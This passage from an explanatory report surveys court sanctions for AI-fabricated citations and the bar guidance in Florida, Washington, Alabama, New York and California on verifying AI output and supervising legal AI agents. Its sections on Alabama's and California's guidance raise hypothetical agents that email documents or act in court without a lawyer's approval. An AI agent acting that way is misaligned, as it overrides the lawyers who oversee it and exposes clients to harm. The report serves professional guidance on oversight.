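Most penalties are small. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded Charlotin's database on October 12, 2026, and found 587 American entries involving a lawyer. Only 158 recorded a payment of more than a dollar, and the median payment was $3,000. About one in five entries recorded a professional sanction. The largest sum, $110,204.38 in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, includes an award of the other side's fees. The lawyers in that case had deleted their fake citations but left the legal claims those citations supported, much as Rollo did, and the judge called this a coverup.

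Fines are often less severe than the other penalties courts impose for fabricated citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case over false citations and later ordered the responsible lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed him. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a Massachusetts insurance dispute in which a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, describes a judge who removed lawyers on both sides of one case.

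Lawyers outside the United States have faced penalties too. An Ontario lawyer had to pay C$31,150 in disciplinary costs. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called this the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal. In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer over a submission full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes, according to So's *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (2026).

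### Appeals courts in 2026

Trial judges developed most of these rules on their own. In 2026, three federal appeals courts addressed fabricated citations in their own cases, and all three placed responsibility on the lawyer regardless of the tool used.

In February, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*. The court wrote that it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had "accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming". She had named Casetext and vLex, two products made for lawyers, among her sources, and the court did not determine which one had produced the errors.

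In April, the Sixth Circuit considered a specialist tool more directly in *United States v. Farris*. Counsel admitted using CoCounsel, which is sold by Westlaw's publisher. The court said the risk persists "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Switching from a general chatbot to a product built for legal research therefore does not satisfy a lawyer's duty to check.

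The Ninth Circuit imposed the most severe sanctions. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, in June, it fined the lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practicing before it for six months, and required their firm to file certifications about AI for two years. The lawyers had filed a motion to correct their errors without disclosing that AI had caused them. The court said that candor in that motion might have reduced their penalty, and that a lawyer who discovers such an error must immediately disclose it and its source to the court and the other side.

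*Lnu* requires more than withdrawal. If Brandt's partner learned the day after filing that her agent had invented a case, quietly substituting a corrected brief would remove the false statement, but in the Ninth Circuit she would also have to explain that an AI agent wrote it.

### Ayinde and Al-Haroun in England

England's High Court dealt with two cases together in June 2025 as *Ayinde*. In the first, a junior barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a homelessness claim against a London council. She denied using AI to write the document. The judges concluded that she had either used it and given an untruthful account or deliberately included fake cases. In the second, *Al-Haroun*, a claimant was seeking about £90 million from Qatar National Bank, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited for him did not exist. The claimant had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied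 on it. The judges found it extraordinary that a lawyer would depend on a client for the accuracy of legal research.

The English judges listed powers that run from a public rebuke and costs orders to contempt of court and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. The barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings, but the judges chose not to start them, partly because she was so inexperienced and there were questions about her supervision. They referred her and the solicitors to their regulators. They also warned that written guidance alone was not enough, and that heads of chambers and managing partners had to take practical steps to ensure lawyers followed it. American judges have so far been more willing to give a firm credit for simply having a written policy.

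### Counting the cases

Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by November 23, 2026. The most recent breakdown by type of party is Vaquill's, from October, when the total was 2,184. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 (about 59%) involved pro se litigants and 587 involved lawyers. About 20 involved neither, and one was counted in both groups. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

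These are counts of decisions. Charlotin includes a case when a court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on invented material. He says he does not track all fake citations. An entry may record only a warning. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) cautions that the list is not definitive, because volunteers send in many of the cases. Charlotin's coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get, so the country's large share of the total doesn't prove that American lawyers are more careless.

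Nobody can turn the database's count of cases into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. That number is certainly growing. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which a detector flagged about 1% as AI-written in 2023 and 18% in 2026. Detectors make mistakes, and a complaint usually cites much less case law than a brief. But if AI use has risen anywhere near that fast, the count could climb steeply even as each AI-assisted filing became less likely to contain a fake citation. The database also misses every fake that neither the judge nor the other side noticed. The number of those is also unknown, and could be large in small cases where nobody has the money to check.

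### What a signature now certifies

Courts responded first with local orders, many of which made lawyers disclose their use of AI. The Northern District of Texas, for example, requires a disclosure on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI, according to Restrepo and colleagues. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI but did not adopt it.

Florida replaced its local orders with one statewide rule. On May 28, 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) amended Rule 2.515, which governs signatures on court papers. Since June 15, anyone who signs a filing, with or without a law license, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". After giving the signer notice and a hearing, a judge may respond to a false representation with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. In a separate order the same day, the court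 barred Florida's lower courts from imposing their own requirements to disclose AI use or certify accuracy.

The new text does not mention AI. It also seems stricter than Rule 11. Florida signers vouch for the general merit of a document only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief", but the clause on citations has no such qualification. A lawyer who checked carefully and still missed one fake would have made an untrue representation, although the judge could decide not to punish it. It is somewhat unclear whether "accurately cited" covers a brief like Rollo's, which cited real cases for propositions they did not support. A court would probably want the words to cover at least misquotation.

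New York's rule, 22 NYCRR Part 161, took effect on June 1, 2026, and leaves more to individual judges. According to Williams, the court system permits AI and offers a model rule that each judge may adopt. If a judge adopts it, anyone using AI must understand the tool's "capabilities and limitations", carefully review the filing, and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated material. Whoever signs the filing certifies that this review took place. A separate New York rule already made signers answerable for frivolous filings.

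Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, thinks lawyers can't do what the rule requires. They can check whether a citation exists, but they can't easily learn a tool's limitations because there is little independent evidence about them. He also points out that reviewing a draft won't reveal a controlling decision that the agent overlooked. The lawyer would have to repeat the research to find it. Florida's promise avoids the first problem because it covers only the authorities identified in the filing, but it doesn't address missing ones.

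### Whether sanctions deter

Judges justify these penalties mainly as deterrence. Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is enough to deter the lawyer or others in a similar position from repeating the conduct. Wilner believed that the *Lacey* lawyers had already learned their lesson but penalized them anyway to deter others.

The best evidence that sanctions work is a recent decline in cases of fabricated citations. Robert reports that Charlotin's count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, while AI use was presumably still rising. The fourth-quarter count is 117 so far, but it is certain to grow because the quarter has weeks left and new decisions take time to reach the database. Charlotin's total rose by 150 between October 10 and late November, which is more than the 117 cases from the fourth quarter, so some of the additions must belong to earlier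 periods. Further additions may shrink the decline through September a little, but it looks real.

Robert reports that Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and regards hallucination as largely a technical problem. If he is right, the numbers would have fallen without any fines. Comparing lawyers with pro se litigants could test this. Lawyers read about sanctions and can lose their licenses, so deterrence should reduce their cases faster than those of pro se litigants, whereas better software should help both groups. No one has published quarterly figures that compare the two. The yearly figures are not encouraging, since lawyers' entries for 2026 had far exceeded the total for 2025 before mid-October.

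Experience since *Mata* is also evidence against deterrence. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls expecting in 2023 that the publicity around *Mata* would stop lawyers from repeating the mistake, an assumption he calls naive. Ochsner reports in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that Charlotin was recording five or six cases a day by December 2025. According to the Daily Journal, Manasco lamented in *Johnson* that reprimands and modest fines had not been enough.

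Some lawyers repeat the error after being caught. Charlotin records that in *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a December 2025 federal case in Mississippi, the court found five other cases in which the same firm or attorney had confessed to misusing AI, despite attending training. The judge disqualified counsel and ordered an audit of all their past filings. Masnick (2026), in *ai hallucinations*, describes lawyers for an anti-pornography group who replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected one that contained more.

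The size and timing of the penalties may explain part of this. The median payment of $3,000 is about what a lawyer charging $400 an hour bills in a day, and only lawyers who are caught pay it. Public embarrassment and a lost client probably hurt more. Judges also vary the penalty mostly according to how the lawyer behaves once the fabrication is discovered, which gives lawyers a stronger incentive to confess promptly than to check their citations in the first place. Disqualification and lost motions give them more reason to check, although the client then suffers some of the consequences, as Lacey did.

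Fines probably discourage lying about fake citations more than they discourage filing them. Schwartz believed that ChatGPT could not invent a case, and a fine cannot deter someone who sees no risk. Few lawyers could claim to believe that in 2026. Rollo taught his colleagues about the danger and had assigned two people to check his brief. He failed by relying on their check, and a larger fine for somebody else might not have changed that. A filing system that refused any brief whose citations did not match a database would have caught the fakes in *Mata*, but it would have accepted Rollo's brief because every case in it was real.

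## ABA Formal Opinion 512 and the duty to supervise and verify

Bar associations issue guidance to help lawyers avoid bad filings. The best-known example is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued on July 29, 2024. Muchman (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, called it thoughtful guidance. The opinion is not binding, but several state bars have since built on it. It covers tools that answer prompts and does not discuss AI agents, though most of its advice is also relevant to lawyers who use agents.

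### The duties in the opinion

The duty of competence requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what the particular AI tool can and can't do, or to get advice from someone who has that understanding. They need not become experts in AI, but they must keep their understanding up to date, because the committee regarded AI as "a rapidly moving target". The committee also thought lawyers might eventually have to use AI to do some tasks competently.

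The opinion is strictest about confidentiality. Before entering client information into an AI tool, a lawyer must assess the risk that outsiders will see it, or that colleagues who don't know where it came from will misuse it. If the tool is "self-learning", so that one user's input could appear in an answer to another, the client must first give informed consent, and a boilerplate clause in the engagement letter is not enough. The lawyer must explain why she wants to use the tool, what information she would enter, how others might use that information against the client, and how the client would benefit.

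The committee applied this rule even to a tool that only one firm uses, because an answer prepared for one client could reveal another's secrets. An agent with a memory that spans several matters creates the same risk. Even if the partner defending Brandt Pumps has a contract that forbids her vendor to train on anything, her agent could carry the company's settlement figure into a colleague's work for another client. It is debatable whether such a memory makes a tool self-learning, but the committee's reason for requiring consent applies either way.

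A lawyer who doesn't need a client's consent to use AI may still have to tell the client about it. The committee reads Model Rule 1.4, which governs communication with clients, as requiring her to answer truthfully if the client asks, and to raise the subject herself if the AI's output will influence a significant decision, such as when she uses it to predict the outcome of a case. Otherwise, whether she must tell the client depends on what the client expects, the scope of the work and how sensitive the information is.

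In the same passage, the committee wrote that clients must consent before a lawyer enters their information into an AI tool, this time without limiting the requirement to self-learning tools. Read alone, that sentence would require consent for nearly every useful task. The committee probably meant only self-learning tools, because the sentence refers back to the discussion of confidentiality. The Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion 2025-05* (2025) also takes the narrower view, accepting that a lawyer may not need to discuss AI at all if the tool is made for legal work and its contract protects confidentiality.

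The duty of candor requires lawyers to review AI output before they file it and to correct any errors. Opinion 512 treats failure to cite a controlling decision as an error, along with misstatements of law or fact and misleading arguments. Florida's signature rule is narrower, covering only the authorities a filing cites.

Firm managers must set clear policies on AI, and supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the people under them are trained and follow the conduct rules. For outside providers, the committee reused its earlier advice on outsourcing. A firm should check the vendor's credentials and security, get a confidentiality agreement, ask how the vendor screens for conflicts between clients, and find out where it could enforce the contract. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for time they actually spend. Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill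 Time Saved By AI* reports that New York's state bar also tells them not to bill for learning a new tool.

### AI as help that a lawyer supervises

Much of the opinion's guidance on supervision rests on a comparison between AI and the people and companies that help lawyers. A lawyer who sends work to an outside provider must make sure that the provider will do it capably and keep it confidential, and the ABA committee asked the same of a lawyer who gives work to AI. The committee could therefore apply existing duties instead of inventing new ones. Under the same comparison, the lawyer is responsible for the AI's mistakes, because lawyers have always answered for work they delegate.

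Six months before the ABA's opinion, the Florida Bar (2024) had compared AI to nonlawyer assistants more openly in Opinion 24-1. Florida's rule on nonlawyer assistants defines one as "a person", so it does not literally cover software. The bar acknowledged this but thought many of the same standards gave useful guidance. A lawyer must therefore have policies for AI, as for assistants, and must review its output whenever she would have to review a paralegal's. She must verify the accuracy and sufficiency of all legal research the AI produces. These duties apply even if another company runs the AI.

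The Florida bar also considered its older guidance on overseas paralegal services equally applicable to AI. Under that guidance, a lawyer should let the service see only what it needs for the client in question, and nothing about the firm's other clients. Few firms that connect an agent to a whole document store would meet that standard, because the agent can usually open everything the lawyer can.

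The Florida Bar said that lawyers may not leave "the negotiation of claims" to AI, or any other task that needs their own judgment and involvement. A newer proposal from the bar would apply similar limits to agents, as Robert (2026) reports in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*. The ABA committee's wording is a little looser. Lawyers may not leave it to AI tools *alone* to advise clients or negotiate, so an agent could draft an offer that a lawyer then approves.

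The boundary is less clear for routine work that involves some judgment. Brandt's partner must decide which documents are privileged, and a mistake could be serious, but paralegals have long sorted documents for a lawyer to review. An agent could presumably do the same. The partner would have a problem if the agent both sorted the documents and emailed them to the buyer's lawyers, because the agent would then have made the final decision.

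### How much checking is enough

Under Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In the committee's example, a lawyer uses AI to summarize many long contracts. If she reads a smaller set herself and finds that the AI summarized them accurately, she does not necessarily have to read the rest. The committee added that a tool designed for legal work, or one doing a discrete task such as generating ideas, may need "less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's past experience gives her a reasonable basis for relying on it.

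The committee didn't say how many contracts the partner should read, and the number matters a great deal. Suppose Brandt has 1,000 dealer contracts, and she reads 50 chosen at random and finds no errors in the summaries. If 60 of the 1,000 summaries were wrong, she would still have about a 4% chance of finding none in her sample. So at the usual 95% confidence level, she can rule out 60 or more faulty summaries, but not many fewer. To rule out 10, she would have to read about 260 contracts. A sample of 50 may be enough if Brandt wants a rough idea of how many contracts cap damages, but it would be reckless to rely on it when telling a court that none of them does.

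Opinion 512 treats experience with a tool as a reason to check its output less, and this is the easiest part of the guidance to criticize. People tend to check less carefully when a tool keeps getting things right, so experience can produce overconfidence as easily as good judgment. The Washington opinion gives the example of Lola, a fictional injury lawyer whose firm has trained and tested its AI tool. The tool produces consistent results "most of the time", and she has "become complacent" about checking it. The committee wrote the example mainly to illustrate poor communication with clients, but Lola could say that she had the kind of experience Opinion 512 describes.

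The allowance for specialist tools is also harder to justify now. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit warned in 2026 that the risk persists with products from trusted legal vendors. A lawyer's experience with a tool becomes less useful whenever the vendor replaces the underlying model. A lawyer who has tested an agent's contract summaries still knows little about how well it chooses which contracts to summarize.

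The committee's passage on familiar tools is best read as a discussion of competence that leaves the separate duty of candor unchanged. A lawyer must still review the AI's analysis and citations before filing anything, however much she trusts the product. The lawyer in *Farris* could not have used the passage as an excuse. The committee also asked for a *reasonable* basis for reliance, and months of not noticing errors hardly provide one.

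Sampling is also an established method. Judges have accepted software-assisted document review in discovery since 2012, and lawyers commonly test its results on samples because the collections are too large to read in full. If a lawyer had to check every AI summary against the full contract, she would gain little from using AI and might read so quickly that she missed important errors.

This reply is convincing for court filings but weaker for advice that never reaches a court, such as a report telling a buyer that a company's contracts contain no unusual liabilities. No judge or opponent will look for mistakes in such advice, so the client depends almost entirely on how much checking the lawyer thought appropriate. Florida's bar is stricter on this point. It told lawyers not to encourage clients to rely solely on an AI's due diligence report without the lawyer's own review.

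The committee could have tied the amount of checking more closely to how much harm an error would do and how easily a lawyer could find it. A lawyer can detect a fabricated citation in a minute or two, and filing one can end her role in a case, so she should check every citation, whatever tool produced it. The amount of checking should also depend on the AI's autonomy, and the State Bar of California now advises stronger controls and verification as autonomy increases.

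### Washington and Alabama

Washington's opinion of November 2025 expressly covers agentic AI and even future "autonomous" systems. The committee avoided product-specific rules so that its guidance would last. Much of its advice concerns vendors. Lawyers should compare a vendor's promises with industry practice, check whether the vendor has kept them, and find out how it handles information. They should repeat the review when the terms or the technology change, and get technical help if they can't judge the answers. If they use an agent, they may have to do this for every outside service it can reach.

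The committee also described a senior partner, Anne, whose firm has chosen a research tool that protects client information. She introduces the tool with a short email, then gives a junior lawyer's motion a "cursory glance" before filing it. The motion misquotes several cases. The committee faulted her for poor training, missing policies and a careless review. Her firm had examined the tool's confidentiality, but that did not show whether the tool was accurate.

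Washington's position on consent is not entirely clear. The committee criticized Lola for entering a client's information without his approval, although her firm had bought and tested the tool. Elsewhere it accepted that some legal tools require no discussion with the client. The two passages are consistent if Lola's tool lacked adequate contractual protection, but the example doesn't mention the contract.

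The Alabama State Bar's Formal Opinion 2026-01, *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), describes AI as "best understood ethically as a non-lawyer assistant". A lawyer should treat an AI draft like a first-year associate's and review its substance. Alabama is more specific than the ABA about what this review involves. It recommends checking every citation against an authoritative database, comparing factual summaries with the underlying documents, and having a second lawyer or a senior paralegal read a brief before submission.

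The Alabama bar also devotes a section to agents. In its example, an agent detects that someone has opened a new file, drafts a discovery response, emails it to the client and puts the deadline on the calendar, all without further input from the lawyer. The bar advises firms not to use an agent on client matters without "a documented human review checkpoint before any action is taken". It also advises them to write down what an agent may do on its own and to audit its logs regularly.

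The Alabama bar probably meant its checkpoint before *any* action to cover steps with consequences beyond the draft, since its comparison of the two kinds of AI gives emails, filings and calendar entries as examples of actions. Read literally, the advice would stop an agent each time it opened a file, making the agent almost useless. Under the narrower reading, Brandt's partner could let her agent search and write freely, but would have to approve the discovery answers before the agent sent them. The bar did not list the steps that require approval, so a firm that adopts the advice should make its own list.

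The bar also reprinted ten "commandments" for legal agents proposed by the lawyer Steven Cordero. The fifth would keep an agent away from nonpublic information unless the attorney expressly directs otherwise, and a firm can largely enforce that through access permissions. The seventh forbids an agent to hallucinate, but no instruction can guarantee that it won't. Cordero accepts that such principles won't ensure compliance, and the bar concluded that lawyers will always have to oversee agents.

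Better records make that oversight easier to prove. Alabama's opinion recommends that lawyers record which tool they used, what they asked for, what it produced and how they verified it. It also warns that opponents may be able to obtain prompts and interaction logs in some circumstances. Lawyers can reduce that risk by recording that they checked a citation or a figure without adding their opinion of the case.

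### The New York State Bar's guidelines

New York has two relevant bar groups, one for the state and one for New York City. The New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved its 96-page *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on October 31, 2026. The document is guidance and does not amend the state's conduct rules, according to Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026).

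Its structure shows how far the comparison between AI and human helpers has developed since Florida's opinion. Guideline 9D covers "Supervision of Nonlawyers, Vendors, and Automated Systems" under one heading. Guideline 9E covers "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act" separately, which suggests the drafters thought the general supervision guideline was not enough for agents. The glossary has separate entries for "agentic AI" and "AI agent".

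Guideline 3A is devoted to verification and falls under the duty of diligence, whereas Opinion 512 treats verification mainly as part of competence. *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* (Katz, 2026) quotes the association as saying that the guidelines should help "ensure that legal decisions are in human hands".

An earlier report from the New York State Bar Association, approved in April 2024, advised lawyers who use AI in a case to tell the client. The state's court rule on AI, Part 161, does not require lawyers to tell judges, according to the New York Unified Court System's *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System* (2026).

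### Where the bars agree and differ

The ABA, Florida, Washington and Alabama all hold the lawyer responsible for the finished work, whatever tool she used, and none lets AI replace her judgment. None requires her to tell clients about every use of AI. They differ more on client consent and on how precisely they describe the checking a lawyer must do.

| | Consent to entering client information | Telling the client about AI | Checking the output |
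|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion 512 | Required for self-learning tools | Required if the client asks or the output will influence a significant decision; otherwise depends on the circumstances | Depends on tool and task, but lawyers must review everything they file |
| Florida Bar | Recommended if an outside tool will receive confidential information | Required before charging the client for the AI's cost; no general rule | All research |
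| Washington State Bar Association | Sometimes required, depending on the tool and how sensitive the information is | Depends on the tool and the client | Independent checking, with no fixed method |
| Alabama State Bar | Required if the lawyer cannot eliminate the confidentiality risk | Recommended for some uses; lawyers must answer honestly if asked | Every citation and factual assertion |

Alabama's rule on consent looks the strictest. Taken literally, it would require consent even for a business account with strong contractual protections, because no online service can eliminate every risk. But the same list permits lawyers to enter identifiable client information if "adequate safeguards exist", so the bar may have meant to require consent only when a substantial risk remains. A firm that works in several states could avoid the question by asking clients for specific consent at the start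 of a matter. That would probably satisfy all four bodies if the firm named the tool and explained its risks.

### Calls to amend the Model Rules

These texts all interpret rules that do not mention AI, and some lawyers want the rules changed. In August 2026, a New York City Bar Association committee called for a national framework on AI within the Model Rules. Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* quotes the committee's conclusion that AI tools "may assist legal work but cannot substitute for professional legal judgment", a position Opinion 512 already takes, but only as advice.

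*What Washington Attorneys Need to Know Now* (2026), an article in Washington State Bar News, gives a more practical reason for change. It accepts that a Washington lawyer who skips a citation check and files false material can be disciplined under the current rules, but objects that the rules don't state exactly what verification and disclosure require. Lola could read all of her state's advisory opinion and still not know how many of her tool's results to check.

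The ABA does not appear to have acted on the New York City proposal. Its House of Delegates, which votes on changes to the Model Rules, normally meets in February and August, so an amendment before 2027 was unlikely. California may move first, because the State Bar of California's *Agenda Item 6.3* mentions forthcoming proposals to amend the state's conduct rules.

Even a successful national amendment would reach lawyers slowly. The ABA added a comment on understanding "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology" in 2012, but Washington did not adopt its version until 2016. AI agents could change a lot in four years, so a new rule would probably have to state general duties and leave the details to ethics opinions, much as the current rules do.

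## California's 2026 guidance on AI agents

In 2025, the California Supreme Court explicitly asked the state bar to consider AI agents. The bar has since published guidance on which acts an agent must not perform unsupervised. It has also drafted comments to the conduct rules. Such comments have more authority than guidance, but the drafts hardly address agents. The legislature then passed its own law, which takes effect in January 2027.

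### From the court's letter to the guidance

The State Bar of California, which licenses and regulates the state's lawyers, published advisory guidance on generative AI in 2023. The California Supreme Court later directed the State Bar to consider moving the principles of that guidance into the official comments to the conduct rules, and asked whether the comments should also cover "agentic AI" tools. Navarrete (2025) conveyed the court's request in *Comments for the Rules of Professional Conduct*, a one-page letter dated August 22, 2025.

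The bar's ethics committee handled the update. According to *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026), the committee's AI working group brought in outside experts and watched live demonstrations of agents. The bar's Board of Trustees approved the Practical Guidance on May 14, 2026. It replaced the 2023 version and, like that version, is advisory.

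### What the guidance asks of lawyers who use agents

The committee described agentic systems by what they can do without prompting, such as revising a pleading over several rounds, preparing discovery responses and handling client intake. It applied the whole document to any present or future system that generates outputs, recommendations or actions, so a vendor can't avoid the guidance by renaming a product.

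Under the guidance, lawyers must not let an agent make substantive legal determinations, communicate legal advice, prepare and file pleadings, or otherwise act as a representative without "meaningful" supervision and review by a lawyer. The committee did not define "meaningful", but it listed what a lawyer has to understand about an agent: how much autonomy it has, when it may act unprompted, which data it can access, and what safeguards would prevent errors.

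The committee was strictest about dealings with courts. A lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to a court, and must not let AI "autonomously file documents, communicate with the court, or make representations" for her. "Autonomously" probably applies to all three acts, in which case an agent may still submit a motion that the lawyer has read and approved, as a clerk would.

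On confidentiality, the committee distinguished a chatbot used in isolation from an agent with continuing access to a firm's email, client files and calendars. Lawyers must limit and monitor that access, partly because a badly configured agent could disclose one client's information in another client's matter. They also must not set up an agent so that it can send client information outside the firm on its own "without appropriate safeguards and human review".

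Taken literally, that last requirement would rule out most agents on the market, because they send file text to a vendor's model without human review. The committee can't have intended this, since it advises on configuring agents that have access to client files. It was probably thinking of recipients such as opponents and courts. It addresses vendors separately, telling lawyers to examine terms of use and security and not to rely on marketing claims. But its examples of outside transmission include "data transfers", which doesn't fit that reading well.

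All these limits rest on the principle that oversight must increase with an agent's autonomy. An agent can decide which issues to pursue and in what order, so it may shape a lawyer's strategy before she sees a draft. Suppose the agent working for Brandt Pumps wrongly concludes at an early step that the limit on damages in the sales contract is invalid. It would then search only for other arguments. The partner could receive a motion that omits the best argument, even though every citation is accurate.

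Under the ABA's Formal Opinion 512, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. California's guidance also calls for more checking when a system is more autonomous. The California committee told lawyers to reassess a system periodically, because vendors change their models, and whenever they give it a new kind of task. The committee did not specify which checks suit each level of autonomy, so each firm has to decide for itself.

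### Why the duty to supervise an agent comes from competence

In a footnote, the State Bar of California explains that it uses "supervise" in its ordinary sense except when referring to Rules 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3, which concern people. It adds that "the duty of competence requires a lawyer to supervise technological agents". California therefore bases this duty on Rule 1.1, whereas the Florida and Alabama bars compare AI to a nonlawyer assistant, the subject of Rule 5.3.

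The guidance bases the duty to supervise an agent on competence, which applies to every lawyer, not just to managers and supervisors. A first-year associate who runs an agent must therefore supervise it even if no human reports to her. The guidance also tells junior lawyers not to follow a superior's instruction to use an agent in a way that would break their own duties.

Applying the competence rule instead of Rule 5.3 also affects how a lawyer can defend herself when something goes wrong. Rule 5.3 treats the helper's conduct as separate from the lawyer's. Broadly, a lawyer answers for a paralegal's misconduct if she ordered or approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing. She also answers for her own failure to supervise. Under the competence rule, the agent's work is part of the lawyer's own service to the client, so a disciplinary body has no second person's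 conduct to consider and the only issue is whether she performed that service competently.

The choice may be lenient in one respect, however. A lawyer violates California's Rule 1.1 only by failing to perform competently "intentionally, recklessly, with gross negligence, or repeatedly" (the full rule is in Backer (2026), *Califonia Committee on Professional Responsibility and Conduct (COPRAC) CAll for Coments*), whereas Rule 5.3 requires reasonable efforts. If the partner carelessly fails once to check her agent's work, she may not have violated Rule 1.1, although the same lapse in supervising a paralegal could violate Rule 5.3. She could still face a malpractice claim, a court sanction or discipline under another rule.

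Rule 5.3 still applies to the people who operate the software. If a paralegal at the partner's firm runs the agent, the partner must supervise the paralegal under Rule 5.3 and the agent under Rule 1.1.

### Two drafts of the rule comments

The committee proposed new comments to six conduct rules and revised some of them after the first public comment period closed on May 4, 2026. The second closed on August 6. Ambrogi (LawNext, 2026) contrasts the proposals with the ethics opinions most states have issued and calls California's approach "more muscular".

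A comment to Rule 1.1 in the first draft would have required lawyers to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client. Ambrogi pointed out that the comment had no exception for routine or low-stakes work. If the partner's agent summarized 1,000 dealer contracts for her to rely on, she would apparently have had to verify every summary.

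The committee replaced this in June. The second draft would require a lawyer to exercise professional judgment over "all aspects" of her use of technology, including inputs and outputs. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that a specific duty to verify remains only for legal authorities. The lawyer would have to check that they exist and are accurate, whether she cites them to a court, a client or another party.

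The second draft has a narrower verification requirement than the first but is broader in other respects. The partner could use her judgment to check a sample of the summaries, but she would also have to consider what she gave the agent, such as whether the folder contained all the contracts. The first draft did not cover that directly, because a missing contract is a fault in the input. The second draft would also apply to a motion that cites only real cases but overlooks the contract's limit on damages.

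The committee weakened the comment on telling clients about the use of technology. The first draft required a lawyer to inform the client when the lawyer's use of technology posed a significant risk or materially affected matters such as the cost of the work. Under the second draft, the lawyer is to evaluate the duty to communicate in light of the circumstances, but the draft does not specify when the lawyer must inform the client.

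The comment to Rule 5.3, which did not change between drafts, would require lawyers to instruct and supervise nonlawyer assistants in their use of technology, including AI. It thus treats AI as something an assistant uses, consistent with the footnote in the guidance.

### When exposing information counts as revealing it

California's Rule 1.6 forbids lawyers to "reveal" confidential client information. A proposed comment would define that word to include exposing the information to a technological system, even if no human ever reads it. In the first draft, exposure counted if it created a "material risk" that someone would access, keep or use the information in a way inconsistent with the lawyer's duty. The second draft raises this to a "substantial risk". To judge the risk, a lawyer would consider:

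- whether the system retains data or uses it for training;
- what security measures protect it;
- whether unauthorized users or third parties could gain access.

The definition matters more in California than it would in most states because California's Rule 1.6, unlike the ABA's version, has no exception for implied authority. A lawyer who "reveals" a file to an AI tool would therefore ordinarily need the client's informed consent. Under the definition, whether she needs that consent could depend on how carefully she chooses a vendor.

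Giving an agent access to a folder could count as exposure before the agent opens anything. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a judge in Kansas treated that kind of access as submission under a protective order. The California draft is more flexible, since giving access to a well-secured system that neither keeps nor reuses the data would probably not create a substantial risk. The partner could let her agent search the Brandt folder under a strict business contract without revealing the folder's contents, but she would probably reveal them by giving the same access to a consumer product that trained on its users' files.

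The guidance still uses the lower threshold. Under it, lawyers should get informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that may present "material risks". The Board approved that wording a month before the committee revised the comment. If the second draft becomes final, the bar will need to reconcile the guidance with the comment.

### What has happened since August

The comments remain proposals until the committee takes them to the Board and the California Supreme Court then adopts them. On September 3, California Courts Newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026) still described the new rules as "on the horizon", and neither the Board nor the court appears to have acted on them by early December.

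The legislature moved faster. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 574 on September 30, and it applies from January 1, 2027. The text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), forbids lawyers to "delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence". A lawyer who uses generative AI to assist her must also:

- keep confidential, personal and other nonpublic information out of any system unless access to it is limited to her and people she has authorized, who must have a duty to protect it;
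- take reasonable steps to verify the AI's output and correct errors in whatever she uses;
- disclose her use of generative AI to the court for all documents she submits.

The disclosure duty is the opposite of Florida's policy, which stops lower courts from imposing their own disclosure requirements. Read literally, the duty would apply even if a lawyer used AI only to shorten a paragraph.

The law also amends the state's procedural code to bar court papers from containing any citation that a lawyer responsible for the paper has not "personally verified". The law firm Holland & Knight reads this as covering every citation, including those from an associate or an old brief (Carolino, 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*). A lawyer who signed a brief after leaving the checking to a paralegal would violate the rule. But the amended section does not apply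 to discovery motions, the type of filing that contained the Butler Snow partners' fabricated citations in *Johnson v. Dunn*. In California, the general duty to verify AI output would still cover such a motion.

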